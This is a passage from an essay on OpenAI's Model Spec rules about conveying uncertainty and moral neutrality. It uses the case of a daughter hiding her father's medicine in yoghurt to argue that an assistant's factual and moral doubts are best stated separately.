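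OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says that, as a rule of thumb, the assistant should communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and should be more explicit when its doubt is greater or a wrong answer could do more harm. The document then lists five causes of uncertainty, which the examples in this table apply to the daughter's case.

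| Cause of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge or reasoning | Whether this tablet is safe to crush |
| Outdated information | Whether the guidance has changed since the model's training |
| The user's intent | Whether "is it right" is about the law or her conscience |
| Limits of what anyone can know | What her father would have said ten years ago |
| Predictions | Whether he will notice the taste |

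Like Prabhudesai and colleagues' taxonomy of uncertainty, this list of causes leaves out moral uncertainty. Doubt about the user's intent is interpretive, and the other causes are factual. One remedy OpenAI gives for low confidence is to use a tool to gather more information, which would help with a factual doubt but not with a moral one.

Under a separate rule for moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI defends this rule on the grounds that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but accepts that it may be controversial because the assistant may stay neutral about things that some people consider wrong.

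The rule has an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly say that these are wrong. It should also answer plainly where there is no moral ambiguity. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. "Yes, of course they should!" is a good answer, while describing the question as complex, with many perspectives, is a violation.

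These rules suit questions on which the assistant is certain and questions on which it should stay neutral, but they leave little room for a moral view it holds with 80% confidence. The daughter's question falls between these two kinds, because hiding a tablet in yoghurt is not as clearly wrong as slavery, nor as clearly acceptable as letting tall people play basketball.

The closest example in the document is a user who asks whether to break up with a man she may no longer like. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only she can decide what's right for her, and asks when her feelings began to change. Answering "Honestly? Yes" is a violation because it makes the decision for her. The approved reply is reasonable for a question about her own relationship, but the daughter is deciding what will happen to someone else, who has the most at stake, and "only you can decide what's right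 for you" leaves that person out.

### Opinions as "inherently subjective"

If the daughter asks outright for the assistant's opinion, OpenAI wants the assistant to frame any opinion it gives as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty".

The natural reading of the rule is that opinions can't be wrong. That is true of anchovy ice cream, the document's example of a personal preference, since someone who hates it isn't unsure whether it is nice. Applied to the hidden medicine, the rule suggests that moral judgments are like tastes, a view close to individual relativism or non-cognitivism. It fits non-cognitivism better, because even an individual relativist can be unsure what her own values imply.

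OpenAI may not have meant to take a position on the nature of ethics. The rule covers all opinions, including those about a user's poem. Treating moral judgments as tastes also fits badly with telling the assistant to state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI's later essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that no answer is correct, or only that people disagree about which one is, which a moral realist could accept.

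She could also accept several practical reasons for the rule. A user who reads "I'm not sure" might look for a fact that would settle the matter, whereas one who reads "this is just my opinion" knows to weigh it for herself. Developers can check an assistant's calibration on facts but not on moral opinions, so a stated degree of moral confidence may have little basis. A company whose users belong to many religions and parties has reason not to sound like a moral authority. Someone who asks what an assistant thinks of her haiku probably wants its opinion.

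None of these reasons requires the assistant to omit its doubt. Calling a statement an opinion tells the user whose view it is but not how firmly the assistant holds it, so the assistant can add its uncertainty, as in "That's only my view, and I'm not sure of it." Similarly, in OpenAI's approved reply to "Are you conscious?", another question that nobody can check, the assistant says that it is "quite uncertain".

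Under the 2025 rules, the daughter would usually get a neutral answer, or an opinion labelled subjective if she insisted on one. She wouldn't learn from either how sure the assistant is that the trick is acceptable. The neutral default also outranks the guidance on expressing uncertainty. A user has to override neutrality explicitly, whereas context alone can override that guidance.

### Later versions of the rules

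OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe smaller updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenagers, and mention no change to the rules on moral questions. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision reorganised the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

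Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If that applies to moral questions, the daughter could get a real opinion by asking for one. In the 2025 version of the rulebook, when a user demanded that the assistant pick a side in a debate, the approved reply was to flip an imaginary coin.

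Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them philosophically similar. He quotes a new passage warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out consequences the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant could follow this advice and still tell the daughter which part of her question is moral.

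### The argument for separate statements

The case for stating the two kinds of doubt apart has three premises, and the first is close to OpenAI's rule of thumb.

1. An assistant should convey doubt that would change what the user does.
2. Factual doubt calls for evidence, and moral doubt calls for reflection.
3. A merged hedge hides which of these the user needs.
4. So the assistant should state its factual and moral doubts separately.

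The conclusion applies only when the assistant has both kinds of doubt and each would make a difference. If it is sure the medicine works, it has only the moral doubt to mention.

#### Whether a model may hold a moral view

Saying that an assistant should convey its moral doubt assumes that it has doubt worth conveying. A critic might reply that a model has no standing to hold moral views, because it has never nursed a parent, it won't live with the consequences, and nobody can hold it responsible. The evidence on how stable models' answers are also leaves it unclear whether they have moral doubt at all.

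Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that people can learn from a source that doesn't believe what it tells them. In their example, two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke that the other's latest paper gets the statistics wrong. When Rahij makes the joke, Sonja thinks back to her draft and realises that she did make a mistake, which Rahij knew nothing about. Similarly, an assistant's remark that the father might stop trusting his food could help the daughter, whatever the assistant believes.

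This works better for reasons than for degrees of confidence. Sonja could check her own draft, but "I'm fairly sure you may hide it" gives the daughter nothing to check, so it is worth listening to only if the assistant has good judgment. A developer who doubts the assistant's judgment should have it offer reasons without a verdict.

An assistant that takes no moral stance could still separate facts from values. Suppose it tells her, "The tablets very probably protect him. Whether that justifies tricking him is a separate question, and I don't think it's for me to decide." She then knows that the open question is a moral one, which a pharmacist is unlikely to settle. The critic's argument against moral verdicts from a machine doesn't apply to telling the user which question is still open.

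#### Whether people should defer on moral matters

Deferring to someone means believing a claim on that person's authority. Many philosophers are uneasy about doing this with moral claims, and Landes and colleagues apply the worry to AI systems built to give moral advice. They contrast deference with what they call inspiration. If it starts to rain and Rahij tells Sonja, her knowledge depends on his reliability. If he points at the window instead, she learns the same thing by seeing it herself.

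Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to encourage people to use their own judgment. People who always follow navigation apps get worse at finding their way, and people who always follow a moral adviser might likewise get worse at moral reasoning. Without the adviser, they would be no better at deciding than before. Landes and colleagues also follow the philosopher Shannon Vallor in thinking that moral skills are valuable in themselves, so becoming a better cook or driver couldn't make up for losing them.

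They favour a Socratic design, in which the adviser asks questions instead of issuing verdicts. It might ask the daughter what her father used to say about medicines, or how she would explain herself if he found out. They also suggest that AI advisers might offer new ways of thinking about moral problems, and mention that professional Go players improved after seeing how AI systems play. Go players find out who won, though, which helps them tell good new ideas from bad ones.

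Even if the daughter shouldn't defer to the assistant about the deception, telling her how confident it is can still be useful, because she is less likely to defer if it admits doubt. If it says "You may hide it", she may stop thinking, whereas "I'm not sure this is fair to him" gives her a reason to continue. When the assistant is nearly certain, saying so makes her more likely to defer, so it should also give its main reason and let her judge it for herself.

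The objection to moral deference is also a reason to state moral and factual uncertainty separately. Landes and colleagues accept that deference lets people know things they could never check. The daughter cannot practically work out whether a tablet is safe to crush, so she should take a reliable source's word for it rather than be led through a Socratic dialogue. If she should defer about the tablet but think for herself about the trick, she needs to know which parts of the answer concern each.

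The case against moral deference applies less well here, because Landes and colleagues ask how an adviser could make people better moral agents, not how to get the right result in a particular case. Her father presumably cares more about how she treats him than about her moral development. If she is exhausted and tempted to choose whatever gets her to bed soonest, he might be better off if she listened to a steadier adviser. In her case, a tentative view with a reason seems more useful than a series of questions.

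#### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose a million people ask whether they may hide a relative's medicine, and their cases are similar enough to have the same right answer. If each asks a different friend, and each friend independently has a 60% chance of being right, about 400,000 people will get bad advice. If they all ask one assistant with a 60% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that all million will get bad advice. The expected number of people who get bad advice is the same, but people who asked friends could compare notes, see that the answers differed and discover that the question was open. People who asked the assistant couldn't discover this by comparing notes, because they would all have the same answer.

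This is a good argument against confident verdicts but a weaker one against tentative ones. If a million people hear "I lean towards hiding it, but it's close," many will follow their own judgment, and they won't all choose the same way. A neutral answer also influences people, because it puts some considerations first and leaves others out, and it does so for everyone. OpenAI tells the assistant to give each position attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it, which also takes judgment.

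The case for neutrality is stronger when the question is public. If an assistant nudged a million voters the same way on euthanasia, it could change the law for everyone, including people who had never used the assistant. The daughter is making a private decision, so the assistant's leaning matters less to people outside her family.

#### Hedging on settled questions

An assistant that always mentioned moral doubt would often create a false balance. Suppose the daughter asks whether she may slip her father a sedative so that she can go out for the evening. The assistant doesn't know how strongly the drug would affect him, but the ethics aren't in serious doubt. If it answers, "I'm not sure that's a good idea," its doubt about the drug's effects sounds like doubt about the ethics. It can keep them separate by saying, "I don't know how a sedative would affect him, but drugging him so you can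 go out would be wrong."

Stating moral and factual uncertainty separately therefore makes false balance easier to avoid, as long as the assistant states only doubts it has. The document ranks a confident answer above a hedged one if both are right, and below it if both are wrong. But developers have to decide which moral questions are settled, and they can get this wrong, just as evaluators can misjudge which cases are clear.

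#### Evidence and reflection

Evidence and reflection can each help with both factual and moral doubt. What the father used to say about medicines is a fact, and learning it might do more to resolve the daughter's moral doubt than an evening of thinking. Reflection can also expose a weak factual assumption. She may realise that she has never asked why he refuses the tablets, and that he might simply find them too big to swallow.

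The argument requires only the weaker premise that moral and factual doubt usually call for different next steps. The daughter might still both ring the pharmacist and talk to her brother, but she would know which to do first.

Even the weaker premise doesn't always hold. If the next dose is due in an hour, she may not have time to resolve either doubt, and both would call for the same cautious step, such as asking the pharmacist whether tonight's dose can wait. A single hedge covering both doubts would then serve her almost as well as stating them separately.

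#### What a merged hedge hides

A user who gets a vague hedge can ask "Unsure about what?" in one short message, so a hedge that merges moral and factual doubt does less harm in a conversation than it would in a leaflet. But she has to notice that the hedge could mean two things. If she assumes the doubt is about the medicine, she has no reason to ask. Experiments on factual hedges have found that readers explain the same hedge in different ways.

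OpenAI already encourages the assistant to name the source of its doubt when the source might matter. Its sample phrases include "If my sources are correct" and "If I understand what you mean", but none expresses moral doubt. Adding an equally short phrase that does, such as "if protecting him can justify a trick", would be a small change.

#### Precision and length

OpenAI tells its assistant to avoid expressing uncertainty as a percentage unless a user or developer asks for one. This is good advice for moral doubt, where percentages give false precision. A percentage is easier to defend for a factual claim supported by good trials. An assistant can still separate moral from factual uncertainty without numbers, by putting "probably" and "I'm not sure" in separate clauses.

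Length is a more practical worry, because an explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. In a simple case, separating the two kinds of uncertainty adds only a few words. "I'm not sure that hiding it is right" has eight words, and "The tablets very probably protect him, but I'm not sure that justifies tricking him" has 14. But a real case may involve strokes, drowsiness, the taste of the yoghurt, the father's dignity and his trust in his daughter, and an assistant that hedged about each would make its advice hard to find. It should mention only the doubts that could change what she does. If she would hide the tablet whether or not it made him a little drowsy, the assistant can leave out its doubt about drowsiness.
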